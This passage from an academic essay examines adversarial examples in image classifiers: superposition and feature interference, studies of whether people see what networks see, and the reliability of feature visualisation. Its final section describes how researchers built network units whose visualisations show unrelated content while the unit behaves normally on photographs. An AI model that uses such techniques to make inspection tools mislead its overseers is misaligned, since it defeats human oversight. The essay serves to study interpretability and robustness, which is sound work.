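where the sum runs over all the features other than j. The number fᵢ · fⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The sum is the interference.

Networks can use a bias to remove small amounts of interference. A bias is a fixed number that a neuron adds to its reading before setting negative results to zero. With a bias of −0.3, feature j fires only if its reading is above 0.3.

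Suppose feature j is absent, so aⱼ = 0, and its overlap with each of many other features is 0.05. If three of those features are active at 1.0, they add 3 × 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.15 to j's reading, and j does not fire. If forty of them are active at 0.2, they add 40 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.4, and j fires. The forty weak activations are smaller overall than the three strong ones, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared activations (about 1.3, compared with 1.7).

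Ordinary images seldom do this, partly because overlaps can be negative as well as positive. If each of the forty overlaps were equally likely to be +0.05 or −0.05, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be around 0.06 in either direction. An attacker can raise only the features with positive overlaps.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of numbers, each representing one feature, into a smaller layer and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two hidden units, the network stored only the two most important features if all five were usually present. If each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

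In a network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use all the small weights. When the attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues noted that, unlike overfitting, this weakness may remain even with unlimited training data, because storing extra features this way is the best the network can do. They were hesitant to say how much of this carries over to real networks, and noted that other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

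### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) examined the stronger claim that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Using a similar small network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they tested whether changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and whether changing robustness changed the amount of superposition.

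They couldn't set the amount of superposition directly, so they first varied it by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present anywhere from 100% to 10% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them the network packed into each hidden unit, and the more easily an attack could spoil its reconstruction. However, vulnerability dropped for a while when the features formed opposite pairs.

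Changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the networks are attacked, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with rarer features look less vulnerable, because they have fewer active output units for an attack to exploit.

The researchers then changed robustness by training new networks on equal parts ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary networks trained on data with the same sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one, and adversarial inputs activated many overlapping features only in the ordinary network. The robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter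 as well as their number.

This is good evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in small networks of this kind, but the evidence from a real classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows the full list of features in ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition there directly, and they had no way to manipulate it. They took versions of the network that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes, and fitted sparse autoencoders (the tool that produced the coffee feature) to the activations of each version. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would have the same effect.

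But suppose adversarial training makes a network drop the faint, fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. The network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less and its activations are easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct. The network is also harder to fool, but this may be because the patterns are gone rather than because the remaining features overlap less. The reconstruction result is consistent with both explanations.

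Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary photograph activated 126 on average. A strong attack that worked in many small steps raised this number to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by raising many features slightly. However, a simpler one-step attack raised the number only to 128. The increase under the strong attack may also occur because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activity needs more features to describe unusual activity of any kind.

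### What the overlaps predict about an attack

If attacks exploit interference, someone who knows the overlaps should be able to predict what an attack will look like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this. (The figures for transfer and for the image classifiers below come from a 2026 revision.)

The experimenters used an artificial task in which each input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to compress the list into fewer hidden units than there are classes. The correct class of an altered input can be calculated, so the experimenters did not have to rely on how the input looks to people. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer and left the correct answer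 unchanged.

For a network of this kind, the most efficient way to turn class j into class k is to change each input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which it reads the two classes. So the attack changes every input whose direction overlaps with this difference, including inputs that belong to neither class.

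Suppose a network stores the evidence for five animals in two hidden units, along the directions of the pentagon, in the order horse, cow, dog, cat, bird. The directions of neighbouring animals overlap by 0.31, and those of all other pairs by −0.81. An input contains evidence of 1 for "horse" and nothing else. An attacker who wants the network to answer "cow" follows the rule above.

| | Horse | Cow | Dog | Cat | Bird |
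|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence after | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Network's score before | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Network's score after | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.19 | −0.81 | −0.31 |

After the attack, the evidence for "horse" in the input is still much the strongest, but the network outputs "cow". The attack changes the evidence for dogs and birds most, which would look like noise to anyone who didn't know the layout. A network with five hidden units, one per animal, would still output "horse".

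In the experiments, the attacks an optimiser found closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). This is not very surprising, because in a network this simple the formula gives the direction in which the gap between the two scores rises fastest, and the optimiser follows that direction anyway.

The comparisons between networks are better evidence. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five hidden units, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty.

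Stevinson and colleagues also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Training tends to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere little. If the data contain strong correlations, there may be only one good arrangement, and separately trained networks will all end up with it, apart from a rotation that leaves the overlaps unchanged. The same attack then works on all of them. The share of attacks that transferred to a network trained from a different random start was 5% when features occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in pairs, and 98% when the whole set followed a fixed cycle, so that neighbours in the cycle tended to occur together.

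Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns. Two networks could also share a weakness because they learned from data in which the same things occur together, even if no single pattern in the data is fragile. On this view, whether a pattern is robust or fragile depends on how the network stores it.

### Vulnerability that overlap does not explain

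Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on real images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They forced the activity through a narrow layer just before the output. When they altered an image of a truck so that the network would classify it as a car, the attack also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With two units in the narrow layer, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16.

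The network with ten units was not much more robust than the one with two, though it should have been if interference in that layer were the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Under a weak attack that changed no colour value by more than 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two units and 13.8% with ten. On ordinary images, it was 57.6% with two units and 89.1% with ten. The network with two units therefore kept roughly 20% of its correct answers under attack, compared with about 15% for the network with ten.

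Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to argue that too little capacity isn't the only cause of vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with the number of units. That seems right. The same numbers also suggest that attacks exploited something else when the interference near the output mostly went away, possibly interference in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control.

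It might also have been something else. A classifier can be easy to fool without storing more features than it has room for. For example, Nakkiran's overfitted network only had to separate black images from white ones. The calculation behind the panda attack also applies to a single neuron that stores just one feature.

Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. They suggest that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so superposition may matter most in networks with limited capacity. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper makes a stronger claim, but in the text they say only that superposition is at least one cause and might be the primary one.

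### Does training treat interference as noise?

Suppose interference makes a horse feature fire on an adversarial image with no horse in it. Is the firing a mistake, or does the feature mean "horse, or enough activity in these forty other features"?

The biases give us a reason to call it a mistake. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, when only feature i is present and fully active, the loss includes a term for every other feature j that is roughly

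max(0, fᵢ · fⱼ + bⱼ)².

This term is positive exactly when interference alone makes j fire. Training can reduce it by making the bias bⱼ more negative, so the bias is the result of repeated training against such firings.

Training never had the chance to discourage the response to the cow at night, but it could discourage responses to interference, which is present in small amounts throughout training. An attack produces more interference, enough to push the feature past its threshold. If training gives features their functions, it's natural to say that this feature's function includes staying silent when all the activity comes from elsewhere, and that it fails to do so on the adversarial image.

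I think this argument is suggestive but has a serious gap. In the small networks, the experimenters defined the correct output for feature j as the value of input j, so the loss counts any interference as error. In an image classifier, nobody specifies the correct value for a horse feature in a middle layer. Training changes the feature's bias only to improve the final label, and a negative bias can improve the label in several ways. For example, a neuron that should fire only when both an outline and a mane are present may need a negative bias even if no features overlap. A negative bias in a real network is therefore not enough to show that the bias is there to remove interference.

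A bias also applies the same threshold to activity from any source. In the numerical example, a faint but real horse that activates the feature at 0.2 falls below the threshold of 0.3, while interference of 0.4 exceeds it. Someone who prefers the broad content could say that the feature means "a reading above 0.3", whatever produced it, but they would then have to explain why training made the bias more negative in response to interference and not in response to horses. We can check what made the bias more negative directly in the small networks, but in a classifier we'd have to find out which training images pushed it down.

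Some interference may also be useful. In the vision transformers, the classes that overlapped tended to look alike, such as cats and dogs. Stevinson and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Prieto and colleagues that such interference can help a network and doesn't need to be removed. If a little dog activity raises the cat score because furry animals are hard to tell apart, then the overlap survived training because it helps. A response that comes from an overlap is therefore not necessarily noise.

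Gorton and Lewis suggest that the networks in the relabeling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues learned to recognise real cats because adversarial attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They don't test this. If the combinations are useful, though, it's unclear why the resulting activity should be called noise.

Whether a feature that fires is evidence for the attack's target depends on what the feature is useful for. The dog feature is useful for recognising dogs, so it is still not evidence of a cow when an attacker raises it slightly to increase the cow score, and the argument from biases is unaffected. But an attack may also contain real evidence for its target. In the table, 0.15 of the 0.38 rise in the cow score comes from evidence for cows, and the rest comes from the changes to the other animals. If we average over attacks that start from each of the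 other four animals, the evidence for "cow" rises more than the evidence for anything else. A new network trained on such inputs could learn something true about cows.

Superposition helps explain the random-target version of the experiment more than the next-class version, which produced the more striking result. In the next-class version, every horse would be labeled "cow", so a network that learned from inputs like the one in the table would probably learn to call horses cows. Superposition therefore doesn't obviously explain how the real networks reached 43.7% accuracy, and the explanation may still require fragile patterns that actually predict the class.

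When a feature fires partly because of such a pattern, the argument from biases doesn't support calling that part of the firing an error, because we wouldn't expect training to discourage a response to something that predicts cows. The firing could still be a mistake, as with the doctor and the contaminated blood sample, but we'd need another reason to say so.

Interference below the threshold never reaches the later layers, so it seems to represent nothing, like a stranger's voice leaking onto a telephone line. Once interference passes the threshold, the later layers use it exactly as they would use activity caused by a real horse. If you take the stranger's voice for your friend's and do what it says, you have made a mistake, even though the leak explains how it happened. The same firing can therefore be both a by-product and an error.

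## Do people see what the network sees in adversarial images?

Psychologists have tested the common assumption that no person would give an adversarial image the strange label a classifier gives it. If people tend to choose the same label, the network may be responding to a resemblance that people can also see, and its output looks more like an ordinary mistake, such as taking a cow for a horse in the dark. If people find no resemblance, "horse" may be a poor description of what the network's horse feature responds to.

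Agreement with people wouldn't settle what the feature means, because Fodor's argument applies to people too. Someone who sees a cow at night and calls it a horse might have the concept "horse or cow at night". But people can look again and take back what they said, which is a reason to think they made a mistake.

### A glimpse of an altered image

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people a series of images, each for about 63 milliseconds and followed by flickering black-and-white patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". To make the images, the researchers gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, then attacked all ten at once. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people can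 notice but which doesn't make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look.

Participants made more errors on the altered images than on the originals. Since any added pattern might make an image harder to recognize, the team also tested images with the same pattern upside down, and participants did better on these. In the most convincing test, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, an airplane altered towards "dog" appeared in a session about cats and dogs. If the pattern only made the image harder to recognize, participants would choose the target class half the time, but they chose it more often than that for all three pairs of classes.

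The effect was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that the pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. When they gave 50 other people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, so the pattern may work partly by hiding useful details.

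Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still give the altered cat image its original label. This is their answer to the objection that the alteration turned the cat into something that really counts as a dog. They are judging a person's hurried response by what people say after a longer look, which a standard image classifier can't take.

### Guessing the machine's answer

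Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network AlexNet labeled "bagel". Given a choice between AlexNet's label and a label from another picture, participants chose AlexNet's 74% of the time.

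Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, seven with 200 participants and one with 400. For most of them, they reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, usually close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this is a poor measure of how often people agreed. In two experiments, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, so guessing would produce one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of at least two matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so a group of guessers would score 26 + 37/2, or about 45%. None of the 335 participants matched the network on at least half of the pictures.

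The table sets the original measure beside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
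| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, choose one of eight | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with one altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered texture, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

People agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, but agreement depended heavily on the picture. The picture that the network labeled "chain-link fence" looks like one, while on 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was no better than chance when people had 48 labels to choose from.

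Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments to find out what participants were relying on. One picture, which a network labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. For ten such pictures, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, and 28.5% of the time when the alternatives also suited the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" (chance was 25%). Participants had probably used the orange curve to rule out bad labels, without seeing a volcano. The experimenters picked the competing labels by eye, so some drop was to be expected. But the network could also output any of these labels, and it still gave its own more than 99% confidence.

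Another of their experiments used several fooling images that the same algorithm had produced for each category. A separate group of people had picked out the images that looked most and least like the category, such as a penguin. Participants agreed with the network's label well above chance for the most penguin-like images and below chance for the least penguin-like, although the network was equally confident about both. The network's "penguin" output therefore doesn't depend mainly on a resemblance that people can see, even if some of the images have one.

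Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda, but they think the limits of human eyesight may explain this. Some of these changes are too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that attackers can also fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which people see and ignore. When they made new static-like images and asked people which of three matched a category, agreement was at chance. Choosing images on which ten networks agreed did not help. Two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the other labels also suited the picture.

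### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 steps out of 255, affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed two nearly identical versions of a photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

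With the smallest changes to the images, 52% of participants' choices matched the one the attack was designed to produce, where chance was 50%. For a network that had played no part in making the images, the figure was 85.3%. Across all sizes of change, people's bias toward the intended choice was about 6 percentage points.

Buckner had asked whether people would use the patterns in adversarial images if they could recognise them. People already seem to use them very slightly without recognising them. People and networks may therefore differ partly in how much weight they give these patterns. The faint pattern outweighs the visible omelette for the network, but almost never does for people. Participants in this experiment reported only that one omelette looked more like a cat than another did, and none mistook an omelette for a cat.

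The effect on people also depends on how the network was trained. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that image changes made with networks trained to resist attacks shifted people's answers towards a chosen category, while changes made with an ordinary network did not. Veerabadran's team may have found an effect with ordinary networks because they had people compare two pictures side by side, which can reveal a much smaller bias.

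### Images that a network can't tell apart

An adversarial example shows that a network is sensitive to a difference that people ignore. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looked for the opposite, differences that people notice and networks ignore. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that a layer of a network responds to in the same way as a given natural image.

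To make such an image, the team recorded the activations a(x) that a photograph x produced in some layer. They started from random noise x′ and altered it step by step to reduce the distance between a(x′) and a(x), until the two almost matched. Later layers receive only these activations, so they respond to x′ almost as they do to x, and the network gives both images the same label.

Groups of about 20 people then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. For metamers from late layers of the standard networks, people's accuracy fell to near chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Other networks generally failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too, so the image changes that don't affect a network's response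 seem to be largely specific to that network.

A metamer of a horse photograph looks like noise, but it activates the horse feature and every other feature in the layer nearly as much as the photograph does. Later layers therefore have almost nothing by which to tell the two images apart, so they can't be expected to filter out the horse feature's firing as harmless leakage. If a feature's content depended only on how strongly things activate it, the horse feature's content could hardly include the photograph and exclude the metamer. A theory based on training history could still exclude the metamer, because training rewarded the feature's response to horses and never to this noise.

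A network can learn to ignore the small changes used in adversarial attacks and still ignore large changes that people notice. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers (r = 0.31).

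### Newer models

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, on three benchmarks, networks' agreement with the perception and brain responses of primates, including people, at first rose as the networks improved. That agreement has since levelled off, and in some cases fallen, as networks have matched or passed human accuracy.

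According to *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), adversarial attacks on more accurate networks needed larger and more visible changes, but these changes fell less on the parts of an image that people use to recognise the object. When networks were trained to rely on the same parts as people, the changes fell more on those parts again.

Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. An ordinary photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description of it. Starting from noise, they made images that scored at least 0.6 against "a photo of a bedroom". These images varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, and so did images that matched a string of random letters. Even the most robust classifiers they tested accepted vastly more images than people would, except in a few classes. The images in those classes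 varied along far fewer dimensions and began to look right to people.

On the other side, the survey *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) cites 2023 work in which larger vision-language models gave more humanlike answers about visual illusions. But the survey warns that biases from language affect such answers, and a model could have learned about famous illusions from text. None of these studies repeated the guessing experiments on newer models, but they give little reason to think that people and models agree more about adversarial images simply because models have become more capable.

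### Looking like a dog and looking like it is a dog

Zhou and Firestone suggest that the network's labels seem bizarre partly because a classifier can't distinguish what something looks like from what it appears to be, as people easily do. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, while a classifier has to choose a label from its list. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, so "bagel" may be the best label available.

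The way a classifier calculates its confidence supports this. It gives each label k a score zₖ and converts the scores into probabilities with

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over every label. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and "bagel" scores 12 while the rest score 0. The probability of "bagel" is then about 99.4%. If "bagel" scores 2 and the rest score −10, the probability is exactly the same. Only the differences between scores matter, so a picture that matches every label badly can still get a confident answer. We could therefore read the output as "more like a bagel than like anything else on the list", which might be true of the blob.

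This defence doesn't help with the panda, because "panda" was on the list. It also doesn't cover some nonsense images. People given suitable alternatives didn't think the orange curve looked more like a volcano than like a lighter or a lamp, so the network's answer seems wrong even as a claim about resemblance. Appealing to the network's own standard of resemblance brings back the disjunction problem, because if whatever raises the "volcano" score counts as resembling a volcano, the network can never be wrong about resemblance.

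The argument from forced choice also applies only to the final output. A bird-head neuron doesn't have to fire when there is no bird, since its activation can be zero. If it fires anyway, we might say it represents the look of a bird head rather than the presence of one. Neander's theory would favour this reading.

Some models contain the information needed to tell a real thing from a look-alike. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories. About 700 of the images showed toys, statues, drawings and other look-alikes. They had CLIP compare each image with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a real horse" and "an image of an object that looks like a horse". With the best pair of descriptions, CLIP was right on 81% of the images, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike".

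The team then looked for a direction in CLIP's activation space that separates look-alikes from real things. For each category, they averaged the difference between the two kinds of image in the other 15 categories. This direction alone classified 88% of the images correctly, and combining it with a description raised this to about 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the settings that worked best. Still, a direction learned from other categories worked on horses, so CLIP seems to encode something general about being a look-alike. In ordinary use, CLIP doesn't apply this information reliably, and a search for real objects often returns drawings.

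People may also need a moment to apply the distinction. Cohen and colleagues cite brain recordings by Wardle and colleagues in which an object that resembled a face first produced a face-like response, and the brain distinguished it from real faces within about 250 milliseconds. The glimpses in the 2018 experiment lasted about 63 milliseconds, so the flickering patterns may have interrupted the brain before it could make that distinction.

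Whether a feature's firing is an error may therefore depend on what else is active. If a horse feature fires on a toy horse while another direction marks the object as a look-alike, the network can correctly represent the toy as something that looks like a horse, provided later layers use both. If later layers use only the horse feature, they treat the toy as they would a real horse, and it is harder to argue that the network represents only a resemblance.

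## Does the image that excites a feature most show what the feature represents?

An attacker who wants a classifier to output "horse" can adjust an image until the network's horse feature fires strongly. Researchers often do almost the same thing to find out what a feature represents. They have an optimiser build an image that excites the feature as much as possible, then name the feature after what they see. This method, called feature visualisation or activation maximisation, produced the curves in the study of curve detectors.

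*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's "preferred stimuli" and call the cell an edge detector. Calling the cell an edge detector assumes that its firing represents whatever excites it most.

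### Building the image

If the photograph in a collection that excites a feature most shows a bird on a branch, researchers can't tell from it whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimising an image to excite the feature separates causes from things that merely occur alongside them. When the image starts from nothing, nothing pushes the optimiser to add a branch unless branches raise the activation.

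Let a(x) be the feature's activation on image x, and let R(x) be a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural. The optimiser looks for

x\* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − R(x) ].

It works as follows.

1. Start with an image x₀ of random noise.
2. For every colour value in the image, calculate how fast the activation would rise, and how fast the penalty would rise, if that value increased.
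3. Change all the values slightly at once: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R/∂xₜ, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small step sizes.
4. Repeat until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps.

Unlike training, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If we drop the penalty and start from a photograph of a school bus instead of noise, the same steps can produce an adversarial example that the network classifies as an ostrich.

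Researchers constrain the image in three main ways. The first is the penalty R, which might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage speckle. The second is to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step, so that a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions stops helping. The third is to use another network, G, trained to turn a list of numbers h into a realistic image. The optimiser then searches for the h that maximises a(G(h)) − R(h), so it can only produce images that G can generate.

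### How much of the picture comes from the constraints?

Without constraints, the method mostly produces noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used it to make images that AlexNet assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence, though people could recognise almost nothing in them. Adding a penalty made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

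They also bred images by random mutation, keeping the ones that raised the network's confidence. Zhou and Firestone later showed these fooling images to people. Many contain a detail that sets the class apart from others, such as a grid of buttons for "remote control" or orange on blue for "starfish". These details were enough to raise the network's confidence without the rest of the object.

An invented example shows how the image that excites a neuron most can be nearly all static, even if the neuron responds almost entirely to manes in photographs. Suppose that a visible mane adds 3 to the neuron's activation, and that each of 10,000 pixels adds or subtracts 0.01 times its difference from mid-grey, with the sign fixed at random for each pixel. In photographs, the pixels differ from grey by about 0.1 in either direction, independently of one another, so their contributions mostly cancel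 and leave a total of around 0.1. But an optimiser can push every pixel to its limit of 0.5 in whichever direction increases the activation. That adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50, far more than the 3 from a mane.

Now suppose the experimenter smooths the image by forcing all the pixels in each 10-by-10 block to have the same value. The plus and minus signs within a block mostly cancel, so static can add only about 4. With 20-by-20 blocks it can add only about 2, which is less than the mane adds. The block size therefore determines whether a researcher would name the same neuron after manes or static.

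In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues express this dependence as a formula. For an output class y, a version of the procedure with a learned model of natural images moves the image at each step in the direction

ε₁ · ∇ log p(y | x) + ε₂ · ∇ log p(x),

plus a little random noise. The first term comes from the network under study. The second comes from the model of what images usually look like, which doesn't involve the network under study at all. If ε₂ is 0, the procedure tends towards adversarial images. As ε₂ grows, the results look more like ordinary photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes the same range of choices and warns that, with a learned model of images, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from that model.

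Under weaker constraints, the image optimised to excite AlexNet's "bell pepper" output often shows several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape of a whole pepper, or it may have learned the shape and the optimiser may have failed to coordinate distant pixels. An image generator gives a much more realistic picture, but a generator trained on photographs could paint a whole pepper even if the feature needed only the skin.

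Researchers also adjust the method itself. *Feature Visualization*, an essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that they keep the adjustments that make the pictures easier to understand. This is reasonable when exploring, but it makes clear pictures poor evidence that the features themselves are easy to understand. The network could rely on patterns that researchers remove as noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that a new network could learn to classify real photographs largely from patterns that people can't see. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that some of the noise comes from operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If so, removing that noise would lose little, but it's hard to remove it alone.

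### Do the pictures help people predict a feature's behaviour?

If a picture shows what a feature responds to, someone who studies the picture should be able to predict when the feature will fire. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on the image classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or ordinary photographs.

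In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't, and features that researchers had picked out as especially clear were not significantly easier.

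Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs by asking people about other photographs, which might seem unfair to the synthetic images. They reply that we mainly want to explain how features respond to natural images. That is a good reply for an engineer, but it doesn't quite answer the claim about causes. Photographs of birds on branches will help someone pick out another bird on a branch, even if they never find out whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch.

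Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested more directly whether people understand what causes a feature to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a feature and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the feature more. If the feature responds to a dog's head, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is visible.

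| Reference images | Which photograph activates the feature? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

The first column of results comes from the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, and the second from the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, which had 50 participants for each kind of reference image. Synthetic images gave no significant advantage over photographs on the task about causes, where they should have helped most. Participants who saw them scored only 7 points higher than those who saw no reference images. Someone who knew nothing about the feature could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object. Another group saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and they did no better.

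The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. Accuracy varied a lot between features, though, and a square of fixed size may cover only part of what a feature responds to. The experiment is good evidence that people learn little about causes from these pictures, but the pictures may still be accurate, because people may have missed something in them.

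### A unit that responds to feathers and looks like a doughnut

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a picture can be completely unrelated to how a feature treats photographs. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of feature visualisation. Their new unit A combines the three:

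A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. On photographs, then, the unit responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts. But an optimiser that starts from noise and climbs the activation of A draws a doughnut.

The team fitted a circuit of this kind to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, which lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa. They also developed a method that needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. This method adds parts that are inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and dominate above those levels. When they applied it to another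 network, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

Unit A is like Goodman's "grue". It responds to feathers in photographs and to doughnuts in everything else, so nobody could discover its response to doughnuts from its firing on photographs alone. Normally the only reason to attribute such a disjunctive content is that it fits the firings, but someone designed this unit to respond this way. If a designer's intentions determine content, "feathers in a photograph or a doughnut in a synthetic image" may be the right description, and neither the synthetic picture nor the photographs would show all of it.

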